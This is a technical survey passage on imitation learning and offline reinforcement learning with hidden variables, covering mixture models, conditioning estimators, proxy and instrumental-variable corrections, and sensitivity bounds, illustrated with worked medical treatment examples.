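Machine learning researchers developed their own mixture models. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, by Monica Babeş, Michael Littman and colleagues (2011), assumes that the agent behind each recorded trajectory pursues one of several rewards. The method is again EM, which computes the probability that each trajectory was produced under each reward, then performs inverse reinforcement learning for each reward with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim extended this approach in 2012 with a prior that lets the number of rewards grow with the data.

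In the two-type population, this method should recover two rewards, each favouring a different action by about 2.20, instead of a single reward with a false bonus of 1.52 for repetition. A planner could then serve people according to their tastes. Each recorded choice of 1 multiplies the odds that a person is of the first type by nine, and each choice of 0 divides them by nine. After eight 1s and two 0s, the odds are over 500,000 to one. But the method has the same requirements as the econometric mixtures, and it has no proof that the trajectories determine the rewards. If people also have habits, the analyst must still include the last action in the state to detect them.

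Yunzhu Li, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon introduced InfoGAIL in 2017. It extends generative adversarial imitation learning by drawing a latent code c at random at the start of each episode and giving it to the policy π(a | s, c) at every step. One network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrators', and another learns to predict the code from the states and actions. Training rewards the policy when the first network classifies its behaviour as a demonstrator's and when the second predicts the code correctly. In a driving simulator, where some demonstrators passed other cars on the left and some on the right, the code came to determine the side on which the policy passed.

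The training objective rewards only recognisably different behaviour under different codes, so a code could equally represent some difference between episodes other than the demonstrators' types. Drawing the code at random and keeping it for the whole episode works if it represents a preference that affects outcomes only through the actions, such as the doctors' choice between two equivalent drugs. But if the code represented which of two boxes held a prize, drawing it at random would make the learner open the wrong box half of the time.

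### Variational deconfounding

A neural network can also learn to infer the hidden context directly. For a trajectory τ and a context c, any distribution q(c | τ) gives a lower bound on the log likelihood:

ln p(τ) ≥ E_q[ln p(τ | c)] − KL(q(c | τ) ‖ p(c))

The last term measures how far q departs from the prior distribution of contexts. The two sides are equal when q is the exact posterior, which EM computes for each record. Variational inference instead trains one network to output an approximate q for every trajectory. This makes it practical when contexts are continuous or the inputs are images.

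A network trained this way on demonstrations learns to treat actions as evidence about the context. This is correct when labelling demonstrations, but applying the same network to the learner's own history produces the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2022), by Risto Vuorio, Pim de Haan and colleagues, avoids this error by training the inference network on data from the learner's own exploration. The learner explores without access to the context, so its actions carry no information about it, and the network must rely on their consequences. The network then infers the context of each demonstration, and a policy learns to imitate the demonstrator given that context. When the policy is deployed, the context is inferred from the consequences of its own actions.

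Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone can determine the right policy under strong assumptions, and that their practical method learns it with exploration data under weaker ones. The context must affect how the environment responds. If it affects only the demonstrators' choices, exploration reveals nothing about it, and the learner should use a method like InfoGAIL or clone behaviour conditioned on the full history.

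| Method | Assumed hidden variable | Does the method come with a proof of identification? | Use when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM with choice probabilities | Finite number of types, fixed or Markov | Not itself, but Kasahara and Shimotsu or Hu and Shum give conditions | Solve for each type's best policy, including under new rules |
| Multiple-intention inverse reinforcement learning | One reward per trajectory | No | Choose a reward from the person's own past actions |
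| InfoGAIL | Code fixed for the episode and independent of its first state | No | Set the code by hand or draw it at random |
| Deconfounded imitation | Context that affects the environment's response | Yes, with strong assumptions or exploration data | Infer the context from the consequences of actions |

The proofs differ partly because the aims differ. An economist estimating the effect of a subsidy can't check the estimate by trying the subsidy many times on the same people, so it matters whether the data determine the types. Someone training a simulated driver can watch it drive, which is a fair test of the policy, but only in the situations where it has driven.

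### Removing the type by conditioning

These methods can all go wrong if they assume the wrong distribution of types. Estimating a separate intercept for each person avoids that assumption, but in a logit model it fails when each person's record is short. If each person makes two choices and a yes-or-no covariate changes in between, the estimated effect of the covariate converges to twice its true value as the number of people grows. Each intercept is estimated from only two choices however many people are in the data, and the errors in the intercepts bias the estimated effect.

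Gary Chamberlain found a way around this for a habit in 1985. Let person i choose 1 in period t with probability

P(y_t = 1 | y_{t−1}, α) = exp(α + γ y_{t−1}) / [1 + exp(α + γ y_{t−1})]

where α is the person's type and γ the strength of the habit. Take four periods, numbered 0 to 3, and keep only people who chose 1 exactly once in the two middle periods. Their middle choices were either 1 then 0, or 0 then 1. Given y_0, the probability of 1, 0, y_3 is

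exp(α + γy_0)/[1 + exp(α + γy_0)] × 1/[1 + exp(α + γ)] × exp(αy_3)/[1 + exp(α)]

and the probability of 0, 1, y_3 is

1/[1 + exp(α + γy_0)] × exp(α)/[1 + exp(α)] × exp((α + γ)y_3)/[1 + exp(α + γ)]

The three denominators are the same in both, only in a different order. The numerators have the same total power of exp(α), because both sequences contain the same number of 1s. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves

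P(1, 0 | y_0, y_3, α) / P(0, 1 | y_0, y_3, α) = exp(γ(y_0 − y_3))

The hidden type no longer appears. If someone started with 1 and ended with 0, a habit makes 1, 1, 0, 0 more common than 1, 0, 1, 0, because the first sequence puts the two 1s together. If y_0 and y_3 are equal, both orders of the middle two choices are equally likely for any γ. These people therefore provide no information about the habit, but an uneven split between the two orders would show that the model is wrong.

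In the two-type population, the probability of 1, 1, 0, 0 is ½ × 0.9² × 0.1² + ½ × 0.1² × 0.9², or 0.0081. The probability of 1, 0, 1, 0 is the same, so the estimate of γ is correctly zero. The single Markov chain that fits the same two-period data gives the two sequences probabilities of 0.0605 and 0.0029. Their ratio is about 20.8, so the estimate of γ would be 3.03, the same as the effect of the previous choice in the softmax model that was fitted without types.

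The initial conditions problem also disappears, because the calculation takes y_0 as given and never uses the distribution of α, which can therefore depend on y_0 in any way. But the method discards most of the data. Only four of the sixteen possible sequences are informative about γ, and they account for 3.2% of people in the two-type population. With 10,000 people, the estimate uses about 324 of them and has a standard error of about 0.11.

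Conditioning removes the effect of a hidden type only if the type stays fixed. In the earlier example of drifting types, people choose 1 with probability 0.95 or 0.05, depending on their type, and switch type in about one period in ten. Nobody has a habit, so the true γ is 0. Yet the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0 is 6.3 times as common as 1, 0, 1, 0, and an analyst using Chamberlain's formula would estimate γ at 1.84.

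### Covariates and looking ahead

Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou extended the method to covariates in 2000. If x_t β is added to the index, the denominators no longer match, because each one now contains a different period's covariates. They match again for people whose covariates are the same in periods 2 and 3, and for them the odds are

exp((x_1 − x_2)β + γ(y_0 − y_3))

If the covariates are continuous, hardly anyone has exactly the same values in two periods, so the estimator gives more weight to people whose values are closer. It therefore needs more data to reach a given precision. It also can't handle a covariate such as age or a time trend, which always differs between periods.

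*Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) shows that Chamberlain's derivation also works for forward-looking people if the last choice is the only state. Their continuation values depend on their type in a complicated way that the analyst doesn't know without solving the model. But given the type and the present choice, these values don't depend on the previous choice, so each person's gain in continuation value from choosing 1 is a constant that the analyst can add to α. The derivation then goes through unchanged and cancels both terms, even if people differ in how patient they are.

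This is harder when the payoff depends on duration. In Rust's problem, it depends on how long the engine has been in use, and keeping the engine today changes future payoffs by an amount that depends on both the engine's age and the bus's type. Aguirregabiria and colleagues therefore compare only sequences in which these future terms also match. They assume that beyond some duration, a further period makes no difference. When people look ahead, the data can't determine some effects of duration that they could if people were short-sighted. Aguirregabiria applies the approach to shoppers whose demand depends on which brand they last bought and how long ago.

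### When covariates respond to past choices

Honoré and Kyriazidou's method assumes that past choices do not affect later covariates. Heckman made the same assumption about children when he studied women's employment. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Shin, 2026) drops this assumption. In Shin's model, each person has a fixed type and their own unknown rule for how the covariate responds to its last value and to their last choice, so conditioning has to remove both the type and the rule.

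With three choices after the first, the analyst can still estimate the habit by comparing 0, 0, 1, 1 with 0, 1, 0, 1 among people whose covariate never changed. The direct effect β of the covariate on the choice cannot be estimated this way, however long the record is. To remove the feedback rule, the analyst must compare sequences with the same number of each kind of step, where a step consists of a covariate value, the choice made there and the next covariate value. Matching these counts and the total number of 1s also fixes how often the person chose 1 at each value of the covariate, so the remaining sequences contain no variation from which to estimate β.

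For a simpler model without habit, Shin proves that no use of the observed frequencies, including conditioning, can determine β. He offers two extra assumptions, either of which would let the frequencies determine it. The first is that the covariate responds to the last choice but not to its own last value, which is hard to believe of the number of children in a family. The second is that the first recorded choice and covariate are independent of the type and the feedback rule, which is the assumption that causes the initial conditions problem.

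This matters for imitation because the recorded state is a covariate that responds to past actions, and the learner's task is to estimate how the demonstrator's action depends on it. The result matters less when all demonstrators operate the same machine. If the transition probabilities are known and are the same for everyone, the learner can put them into the likelihood instead of conditioning them away. It can then compare sequences that differ in their steps, which do contain information about β.

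### A habit without a policy

Even when conditioning works perfectly, it doesn't give a learner enough information to act. In the two-type population, the learner can conclude from the estimate of zero that the last action has no effect. But it still doesn't know whether a new person will choose 1 with probability 0.9, 0.1 or anything else, because the method removes α without estimating it. The learner also can't work out from γ alone how much a past choice changes anyone's probability of choosing 1, since that also depends on α.

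Aguirregabiria and colleagues make the same point about economic policy, since predicting the response to a new rule requires the distribution of types. The analyst then has to restrict how types relate to the first recorded state or accept a range of answers. Some averages don't require the full distribution of types. Aguirregabiria and Carro's ketchup estimates, for example, came from a result that recovers the average effect of a forced past choice without it. But a learner that has to act in each case needs more than an average effect.

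In imitation, conditioning is probably most useful for checking a mixture model. If the types are correctly specified, both methods should estimate about the same habit. Aguirregabiria and colleagues build a formal test on this comparison and apply it to Rust's bus data. A clear difference would mean that the mixture is misspecified, for example with the wrong number of types or the wrong link between types and first states. Agreement gives more reason to use the mixture's policy, but it doesn't rule out drift if both methods assume that types are fixed.

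## Hidden causes of both action and outcome in offline reinforcement learning

The methods for hidden types aim to recover how people choose, but they don't show whether those choices worked. A hospital would want to know this before replacing its doctors' habits with a new treatment rule. Offline reinforcement learning tries to answer this from recorded rewards, but a hidden variable that affected both actions and outcomes biases the estimated rewards and transitions. Even a perfect model of the demonstrator's choices does not correct this bias.

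In the earlier example of patients whose charts don't record severity, half the cases are severe, and treatment raises recovery from 30% to 50% for severe cases and from 80% to 90% for mild ones. The first doctor treats 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and in that log treatment appears to lower recovery by 12 percentage points. Suppose a second doctor judges severity better and treats 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. In her log, 54% of treated patients and 75% of untreated patients recover, so her better judgment makes the log more misleading, with treatment appearing to lower recovery by 21 points.

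| Rule for patients with this chart | Recovery predicted from the log | Actual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 75% | 55% |
| Treat half at random, as a clone would | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Treat everyone | 54% | 70% |

A learner that maximises predicted recovery picks the worst of these rules. It does worse than both a clone and the doctor, whose patients recover 64.5% of the time.

Importance sampling, a common way to evaluate a new policy from an old log, fails too. It weights each record by the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the demonstrator's. The doctor treats half of the patients with this chart, so evaluating "treat no one" this way counts every untreated patient twice and again gives 75%. The right weights use her probability of withholding treatment from each patient, which is 10% for severe cases and 90% for mild ones. With those weights the answer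 is 55%. But Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* that an analyst can't estimate these probabilities without seeing the hidden variable.

Basing the weights on the whole recorded history does not necessarily help. Tennenholtz and colleagues construct a six-state example with such weights. When the reward parameter is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, their formulas give the new policy an estimated value of 0.62, slightly above the demonstrator's 0.59, but its true value is 0.12.

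Evaluation is possible under very general confounding if the log includes the probability with which the demonstrator chose each action, a result that Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Chandak and colleagues. A program that randomises its decisions can log these probabilities, but a doctor could hardly supply them.

### How the error spreads through time

Reinforcement learning usually computes Q(s, a) with a Bellman backup, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. To predict what a new policy would achieve, the backup should average both under do(a), as da Costa Cunha and colleagues do in their causally adjusted version. If it averages them over the records in which the demonstrator chose a, confounding can bias the result, and an error in one state's value then enters the value of every state that leads to it.

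Suppose a general practitioner decides whether to send patients to the hospital in the example. Past referrals followed a rota, so nothing hidden influenced them, and the records correctly show that 72% of patients recover at home. With the right treatment rule, 70% would recover in hospital, so patients should stay at home. But the learner estimates that 75% would recover in hospital without treatment, so it sends everyone there and treats no one, and only 55% recover. Confounding in the hospital's records leads to the wrong referral decision, even though the referrals themselves were not confounded.

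When a decision repeats, errors add up instead of averaging out, because at each step the learner chooses whichever action looks better in the log than it is. Suppose patients have a flare-up every month, with severity independent of earlier months, and the discount factor is 0.9. Estimates from the log put the value of never treating at 7.5 discounted recoveries, but its true value is 5.5. Always treating would give 7.0.

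Pessimism, the usual safeguard in offline reinforcement learning, protects against scarce data rather than confounding. A pessimistic learner judges each action by the low end of its confidence interval, so it avoids actions that appear rarely in the log unless the evidence for them is strong. With 10,000 patients, half of them treated, the low ends of the 95% intervals are about 53% for treatment and 74% for no treatment, so the learner still treats no one. More data would only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses pessimism to handle gaps in the data and instruments to handle confounding.

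A hidden variable can also conceal such a gap. If the doctor treated every severe case and no mild one, the log would contain equal numbers of treated and untreated patients, and both actions would seem well covered. But the log would contain no untreated severe patients, so the analyst couldn't learn from it how such patients fare.

### Confounders that change at every step and confounders that last

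In the monthly flare-ups, severity depends on nothing earlier. The recorded states then still form a Markov process under any policy that uses only the recorded state, with transition probabilities

p(s' | s, do(a)) = Σ_u p(s' | s, a, u) P(u | s)

An analyst who can estimate these probabilities and the matching rewards can use ordinary dynamic programming. The log is also Markov, since earlier states and actions don't help predict the next state once the current state and action are known. Testing for the Markov property therefore can't reveal the confounding.

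If severity persists between visits, correcting each step separately is no longer enough. Suppose a hospital treats everyone, then treats again those who did not recover. The first round cures 70%. If severity were drawn anew at each visit, the second round would also cure 70% of the remaining patients, for a total of 91%. But if severity is permanent, 83% of the remaining patients are severe cases, the second round cures only 57% of them all, and the total is 87%. The same chart then has different implications depending on the patient's history, so a good policy should use that history too.

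A lasting hidden variable causes this second problem even if the demonstrator never responds to it. Bennett and Kallus cite work by Hu and Wager on such hidden states, which make evaluation harder as the number of steps grows even though they are not confounders.

### Two imperfect measures of severity

A record often contains signs of the hidden variable. Suppose a triage nurse describes 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones as very ill, and a blood test is positive at the same rates. Among patients of the same severity, the nurse's errors are unrelated to the test's. The doctor doesn't see the test result before deciding, and the nurse's note has no effect on recovery except possibly through treatment.

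Patients with the same note and the same test result can still differ in severity, and the doctor treats the severe ones more often. So if we compare treated and untreated patients who match on both signs, and then average over all patients, treatment still appears harmful, with 60% recovery among the treated and 67% among the untreated.

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen showed in 2018 how to remove the bias completely with two such proxies. Their method uses the note to divide treated patients into two groups, and does the same with untreated patients.

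| Group | Positive blood test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, note says very ill | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| Treated, note doesn't | 61.5% | 62.3% |
| Untreated, note says very ill | 38.5% | 64.6% |
| Untreated, note doesn't | 21.6% | 78.6% |

Among treated patients, a group's recovery rate depends only on its share of severe cases and falls linearly as that share rises. The share with a positive test also changes linearly with the share of severe cases. If we plot recovery against positive tests, every group of treated patients therefore lies on one straight line, which the two groups in the table determine. For each percentage point fewer positive tests, recovery is two-thirds of a point higher.

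Half of all patients test positive. Extending the line for treated patients from 61.5% positive to 50% raises the estimated recovery rate from 62.3% to 70%, the correct figure for treating everyone. The line for untreated patients gives 55% for treating no one. The analyst gets both answers without seeing anyone's severity or knowing how often the note and the test are wrong.

The general method replaces the line with an outcome bridge function h(w, a), where w is the test result and z the note. The analyst chooses h so that

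E[h(w, a) | z, a] = E[Y | z, a]

for every note z and action a, where Y is recovery, and then averages h(w, a) over all patients to get E[Y | do(a)]. For treatment, h is 0.37 after a positive test and 1.03 after a negative one. The second value is above 1, so h is not a probability of recovery. It is a score that has the right average within each level of severity.

If the note were unrelated to severity, both groups of treated patients would be at the same point and would not determine a line. A weak relation is nearly as bad. If the nurse described 60% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones as very ill, the treated groups would differ by 4 points in positive tests instead of 17, and small sampling errors would greatly change the line's slope.

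The proxies must also take at least as many values as the hidden variable. If there were three grades of severity, two groups would be too few to determine how recovery varies across them. The calculation would still produce a number, but it would usually be wrong, and the analyst could not tell this from the table.

### Proxies from earlier and later observations

Tennenholtz and colleagues extend this argument to a sequence of decisions. They use a partially observed Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes over time and produces the recorded observations. The demonstrator chooses actions based on the hidden state, while the new policy can use only the record. At each step, the previous observation takes the place of the nurse's note and the current one that of the blood test.

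The formula requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. For each action, the matrix of probabilities of the present observation given the previous one must also be invertible. With two hidden states and two observations, this second condition means that the previous observation must help predict the present one among patients who receive the same action.

This condition fails if the hidden state changes independently at every step, because the past then contains no information about its present value. A hidden state that persists makes planning harder, but it lets the analyst use past observations as proxies. If the confounder doesn't persist, the analyst needs other measurements taken at the same time.

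A long chart produces large matrices, which are hard to invert accurately. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore propose a second model that separates the recorded state from the hidden state and adds an observation of the hidden state. Their example of such an observation is a doctor's written notes, which software could analyse for signs of the doctor's mood and impression of the patient. The matrices then need only as many rows and columns as there are hidden states.

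They tested this version in three synthetic medical environments, where the hidden variable and the chart each had four possible values. In a typical environment, the error of importance sampling grew as the confounding got stronger, until it ranked a new policy above the doctor's even though the doctor's was better. The proxy estimate stayed accurate. They also searched for less favourable cases and found one where nearly non-invertible matrices made the proxy estimate unstable, and another where importance sampling happened to have no bias. For each environment they generated ten million four-step patient histories, far more than a hospital could collect.

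Bennett and Kallus show that the formula of Tennenholtz and colleagues treats the time steps as if they came from independent patients. Estimating it directly requires averaging over combinations of patients, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of steps. They instead solve a sequence of two-proxy problems, working backward from the last decision. At each decision, they estimate what the new policy would achieve and use that estimate as part of the outcome of the decision before it.

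At each step, the method fits an outcome bridge function, which replaces the Q-function, and an action bridge function, which replaces the importance weights. The bias depends on the product of the errors in the two functions, so it can stay small even when both are moderately inaccurate.

For a finite number of states, Bennett and Kallus give two conditions that guarantee the bridge functions exist. No hidden state's distribution of observations can be a mixture of the other states' distributions, and the present hidden state must retain enough information about the previous one. The corresponding condition for continuous variables is completeness. A proxy is complete for the hidden variable if no nonzero function of the hidden variable averages to zero at every value of the proxy. Bennett and Kallus require only that bridge functions exist, which is a weaker condition but still concerns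 an unrecorded variable.

The choice of proxies also limits which policies the analyst can evaluate. If the previous observation is a proxy, the new policy can use only the current one. The analyst can let the policy use more recent observations by choosing a proxy from several steps back, but older observations are usually weaker proxies. The analyst can also use a logged measurement that won't be available to the policy, such as a reading from an expensive sensor on a test robot.

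Bennett and Kallus first tested their method on a simulated problem with three hidden states, where the recorded state was wrong 20% of the time. Over three decisions, the method's estimates approached the true values as the number of histories grew to 10,000. A standard method that treated the recorded state as the true one gave estimates that varied less but stayed biased for two of the three policies tested.

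They also used a sepsis simulator that records a quarter of patients as non-diabetic, whatever their true status. This is hard for the simplest choice of proxies, because a diabetic whose status is hidden produces the same current observation as a non-diabetic with the same vital signs.

### Value iteration with instruments

An instrument can correct the estimated effect of an action even when the confounder is unmeasured. Here the instrument has to shift the action instead of the state, and affect the reward and the next state only through the action. Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an instrument to estimate transitions and then plan with the corrected estimates.

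In a linear example with invented numbers, x is how far a patient's blood pressure is above its target and a is the change in dose:

x_{t+1} = x_t − a_t + e_t, and a_t = 0.5 x_t + e_t + z_t

The doctor sees that an unrecorded factor e is about to raise the patient's blood pressure, and adjusts the dose to cancel its effect. Patients see whichever doctor is on duty, and z is that doctor's tendency to prescribe higher or lower doses. All the e's and z's are independent, with variance 3 for e and 1 for z.

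A regression of the next reading on the present reading and the dose gives 0.625x − 0.25a. The estimated effect of the drug is only a quarter of its true effect, because doctors raise the dose when blood pressure is about to rise anyway. A learner that uses this regression to bring the expected reading back to target changes the dose by a = 2.5x. A patient who is 10 units above target is then, on average, 15 units below it at the next visit and 22.5 above it at the one after, whereas the doctors' own patients were stable.

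Comparing doctors gives the right answer. When the doctor on duty leans one unit higher, the patient gets one more unit of the drug and the next reading is one unit lower. In general, Liao and colleagues look for a transition function F whose errors average to zero at every value of the instrument:

E[x_{t+1} − F(x_t, a_t) | z_t] = 0

They note that the current state can be part of the instrument, as it is in this example. They fit F against an adversary, much as ResiduIL does for policies, and then run ordinary value iteration. In the example, the learner changes the dose by x, the best it can do from the recorded state. Because it can't observe e, its patients' readings have a variance of 3, compared with 1.33 for the doctors' patients.

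Liao and colleagues prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy given enough data, but the amount needed depends heavily on how strongly the instrument affects the action. Their bound on the required data grows 16-fold when their measure of the instrument's strength halves or when the number of decisions per patient doubles.

They assume that the reward is known and that e is Gaussian noise, independent across steps. They also assume that e adds the same amount to the next state whatever the action. If e instead has the same value at every step, subtracting one transition from the next removes it, just as it removes a permanent type.

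Fu and colleagues allow much more general transitions and let the hidden variable affect the reward, but they assume that it is memoryless, so it cannot influence later rewards or later hidden variables. Their error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of recorded decisions, so both longer histories and more patients help. One of their methods needs the log to cover only the states and actions that the best policy would reach, rather than those of every policy it considers. They tested their methods on synthetic data designed to resemble the records of kidney transplant patients.

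### What an instrument measures when effects differ

The treatment example does not satisfy Liao and colleagues' additive assumption, because treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points for severe patients and 10 for mild ones. Suppose patients see one of two doctors at random. Both treat 90% of severe cases, but the cautious doctor treats 10% of mild cases and the keen doctor treats 30%. Overall, the cautious doctor treats 50% of patients and 64.5% recover, while the keen doctor treats 60% and 65.5% recover. Dividing the difference in recovery rates by the difference in treatment rates gives an effect of 10 percentage points.

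This estimate has the right sign, unlike the comparison in the log, but the average effect is 15 points. The choice of doctor changes treatment only for mild patients, so comparing the doctors gives no information about how treatment affects severe ones. If the keen doctor raised the treatment rate by the same amount for severe and mild patients, the ratio would be 15.

*Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable* (Chen and Zhang, 2021) points out that even a valid instrument usually leaves a range of possible effects. To get a single answer, an analyst must add an assumption about how the hidden variable interacts with the treatment or the instrument.

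### Instruments in medical records

Chen and Zhang use the example of premature babies in Pennsylvania, as do Liao and colleagues. Hospitals with high-level neonatal intensive care units can't take every mother, so health planners want to know who would benefit most. Mothers at higher risk may choose those hospitals, and doctors may send them there for unrecorded reasons. The proposed instrument is the extra time a mother would need to reach a high-level unit rather than a low-level one. Mothers who moved house between two births provide two decisions with different travel times. Liao and colleagues describe a dataset of about 180,000 records.

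Travel time is a plausible instrument for one birth if the analyst accounts for differences between neighbourhoods, but it is harder to defend for two. A family whose first baby needed intensive care might move closer to a good hospital, which would make the second travel time depend on the mother's hidden risk. That risk probably also lasts from one birth to the next, contrary to the assumptions of Fu and colleagues and of Liao and colleagues' main model. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that hidden variables and instruments are both likely to be correlated over time in practice. Chen and Zhang's method does not require the recorded states to be Markov, but it gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate.

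Liao and colleagues also suggest using doctors' preferences as an instrument for sepsis treatment. For similar patients, some doctors prescribe more vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) than others. The instrument fails if those doctors also monitor patients more closely or give more fluids, because their preference would then affect health in other ways. It also fails if the hospital sends its sickest patients to particular doctors.

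### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended these methods more than it has tested them on real decisions. The 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues introduces new algorithms and eleven simulated test environments, including confounded versions of drug dosing, pricing and targeting. One of the algorithms, PACE, uses proxies to correct offline estimates and earned 65% more reward under confounding, so the correction can matter a great deal when suitable proxies exist. But the same researchers designed the environments and the algorithm, so the result does not show how often real records contain such proxies.

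One hospital's log may contain an instrument or proxy that another's lacks. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine several datasets that may differ in this way to estimate what a policy would achieve in a new place. They then apply pessimism to the remaining statistical uncertainty. For a single decision and a simple class of models, their bound on the lost reward halves when the data quadruple. The version for several decisions assumes Gaussian transitions. They support the method with proofs and numerical experiments.

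*Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the log records the wrong action, as when a chart lists a drug that the patient never received. The next state depends on the true treatment, so it helps to identify what that treatment was. Bian and colleagues prove that the chart entry, the reward and the next state together determine a policy's value, provided that the three are independent given the recorded state and the true action. Hidden severity would violate this condition, since it affects both the reward and the next state. The method therefore corrects errors in recorded actions but not confounding like that in the treatment example.

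Bian and colleagues applied their method to simulations and to real sepsis records from the MIMIC-III database. Among the medical applications here, only theirs and Chen and Zhang's use real patient records. The others use synthetic patients whose hidden variables follow rules the researchers chose, so the researchers can compare each estimate with the policy's true value. With real records, nobody knows what would have happened to the same patients under the new policy, so researchers can't check whether the correction brought the estimate closer to the truth.

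## Bounds when the data cannot give a single answer

Many datasets contain neither a credible instrument nor two usable proxies. An analyst can still work out the full range of answers that fit the data, an approach economists call partial identification. Charles Manski derived the simplest version in 1990, which assumes only that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

The doctor who treats 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones treats half of her patients, and 54% of those recover. If the hospital treated everyone, this treated half would contribute 27 percentage points to the recovery rate. The log doesn't show how the other half would have responded to treatment. None of them might have recovered, or all of them, so the overall rate would be between 27% and 77%. By the same reasoning, the rate would be between 37.5% and 87.5% if the hospital treated no one. The true rates, 70%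 and 55%, are inside these intervals, but the intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the log which rule is better. Data on more patients wouldn't help, because with a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the range for the treatment effect is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero.

### Limiting the strength of the confounding

The worst case for treatment is that none of the untreated patients would have recovered with it. For that to be true, the doctor would have had to pick out exactly those patients. An analyst who doubts that she could do so can limit how much the hidden variable affects her choices. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, the limit is a number Λ of at least 1:

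1/Λ ≤ [P(a | s, u) / (1 − P(a | s, u))] / [P(a | s) / (1 − P(a | s))] ≤ Λ

The numerator is the odds that the doctor takes action a when she knows u, and the denominator is the odds given the chart alone. Λ = 1 means no confounding. In the example, the odds of treatment given the chart are 1, because she treats half the patients. The odds when she knows u are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for severe cases and 1/9 for mild ones, so the true Λ is 9.

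The analyst turns this limit into bounds by using treated patients to represent untreated ones. For each treated patient of a given severity, there are (1 − P)/P untreated patients of the same severity, where P is the doctor's probability of treating them. When half of all patients get treatment, these weights average 1, and each lies between 1/Λ and Λ. With Λ at 9, the recovery rate from treating everyone is lowest when every treated patient who recovered has a weight of 1/9. The 54% of treated patients who recovered then represent only 6% of the untreated, so the lower bound is half of 54% plus half of 6%, or 30%.

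| Limit Λ | Recovery if the hospital treats everyone (%) | Recovery if it treats no one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 40.5–65.5 | 62.5–81.3 |
| 4 | 33.8–71.3 | 46.9–84.4 |
| 9 | 30.0–74.4 | 41.7–86.1 |
| None | 27.0–77.0 | 37.5–87.5 |

The intervals start to overlap when Λ reaches about 1.84, so below that value the analyst would wrongly conclude that treating no one is better. Choosing 2 would avoid that conclusion, but both intervals would still miss the true rates. The correct value of 9 gives intervals that contain the true rates but are hardly narrower than those with no limit.

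### When the confounder acts at every step

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a related limit, Γ, on the ratio of the odds of an action under two values of the hidden variable. In the treatment example Γ is 9 divided by 1/9, or 81, so an analyst has to know which of the two parameters a paper uses before judging whether a value is plausible.

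They show how quickly a small amount of confounding can build up. In their example, a hidden coin flip determines the outcome and no action has any effect. The decision maker favours action 1 if the outcome will be good and action 0 if it will be bad. With Γ at 2, the decision maker chooses action 1 about 59% of the time in the first case and 41% in the second. Among episodes where the decision maker chose action 1 all T times, good outcomes are Γ^(T/2) times as common as bad ones. After ten decisions this ratio is 32, and importance sampling gives an estimated 97% chance of a good outcome from always choosing action 1, when the true chance is 50%.

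The bounds are much more useful if the hidden variable affects only one decision and the analyst knows which one. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of sepsis, where an undiagnosed heart condition may delay the first antibiotics, but the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. A crude lower bound divides every positive reward by Γ. In the treatment example, this would give a lower bound of 0.7% on the recovery rate if everyone were treated, compared with 27% without any assumption. Their method avoids such a loose bound by requiring the weights to average 1, as in the calculation above.

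They tested their bounds in a sepsis simulator with a true Γ of 5, comparing a policy that starts antibiotics immediately with one that doesn't. An analyst could rank the two policies for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, but only up to 1.75 with the crude bound. The result depends on later decisions being unconfounded, which was true by construction in the simulator. They also found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps, because few recorded patients follow the new policy for that long.

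Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou (2020) derived bounds for problems with no final step. They replace the product of weights over a whole history with the long-run share of time spent in each state, and search over all the shares that fit both the log and a limit on confounding. The exact search is computationally hard, so in practice they approximate it. They also assume that the confounder is memoryless, as in the monthly flare-ups, where severity is new each time. In that example, with Λ at 9 and a discount factor of 0.9, always treating yields between 3.0 and 7.4 discounted recoveries, and never treating yields between 4.2 and 8.6. These bounds are ten times those for a single visit, so the range is no wider in proportion. The assumption fails in the coin-flip example, where the hidden variable lasts for the whole episode and every decision adds to the same bias.

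### Worst-case values for a deep learner

Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University builds the assumption-free bound into the Bellman backup. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this lower bound on the value of an action followed by the best later choices:

Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) [E(R | s, a) + β Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) V_low(s')] + (1 − P(a | s)) [r_min + β min_s' V_low(s')]

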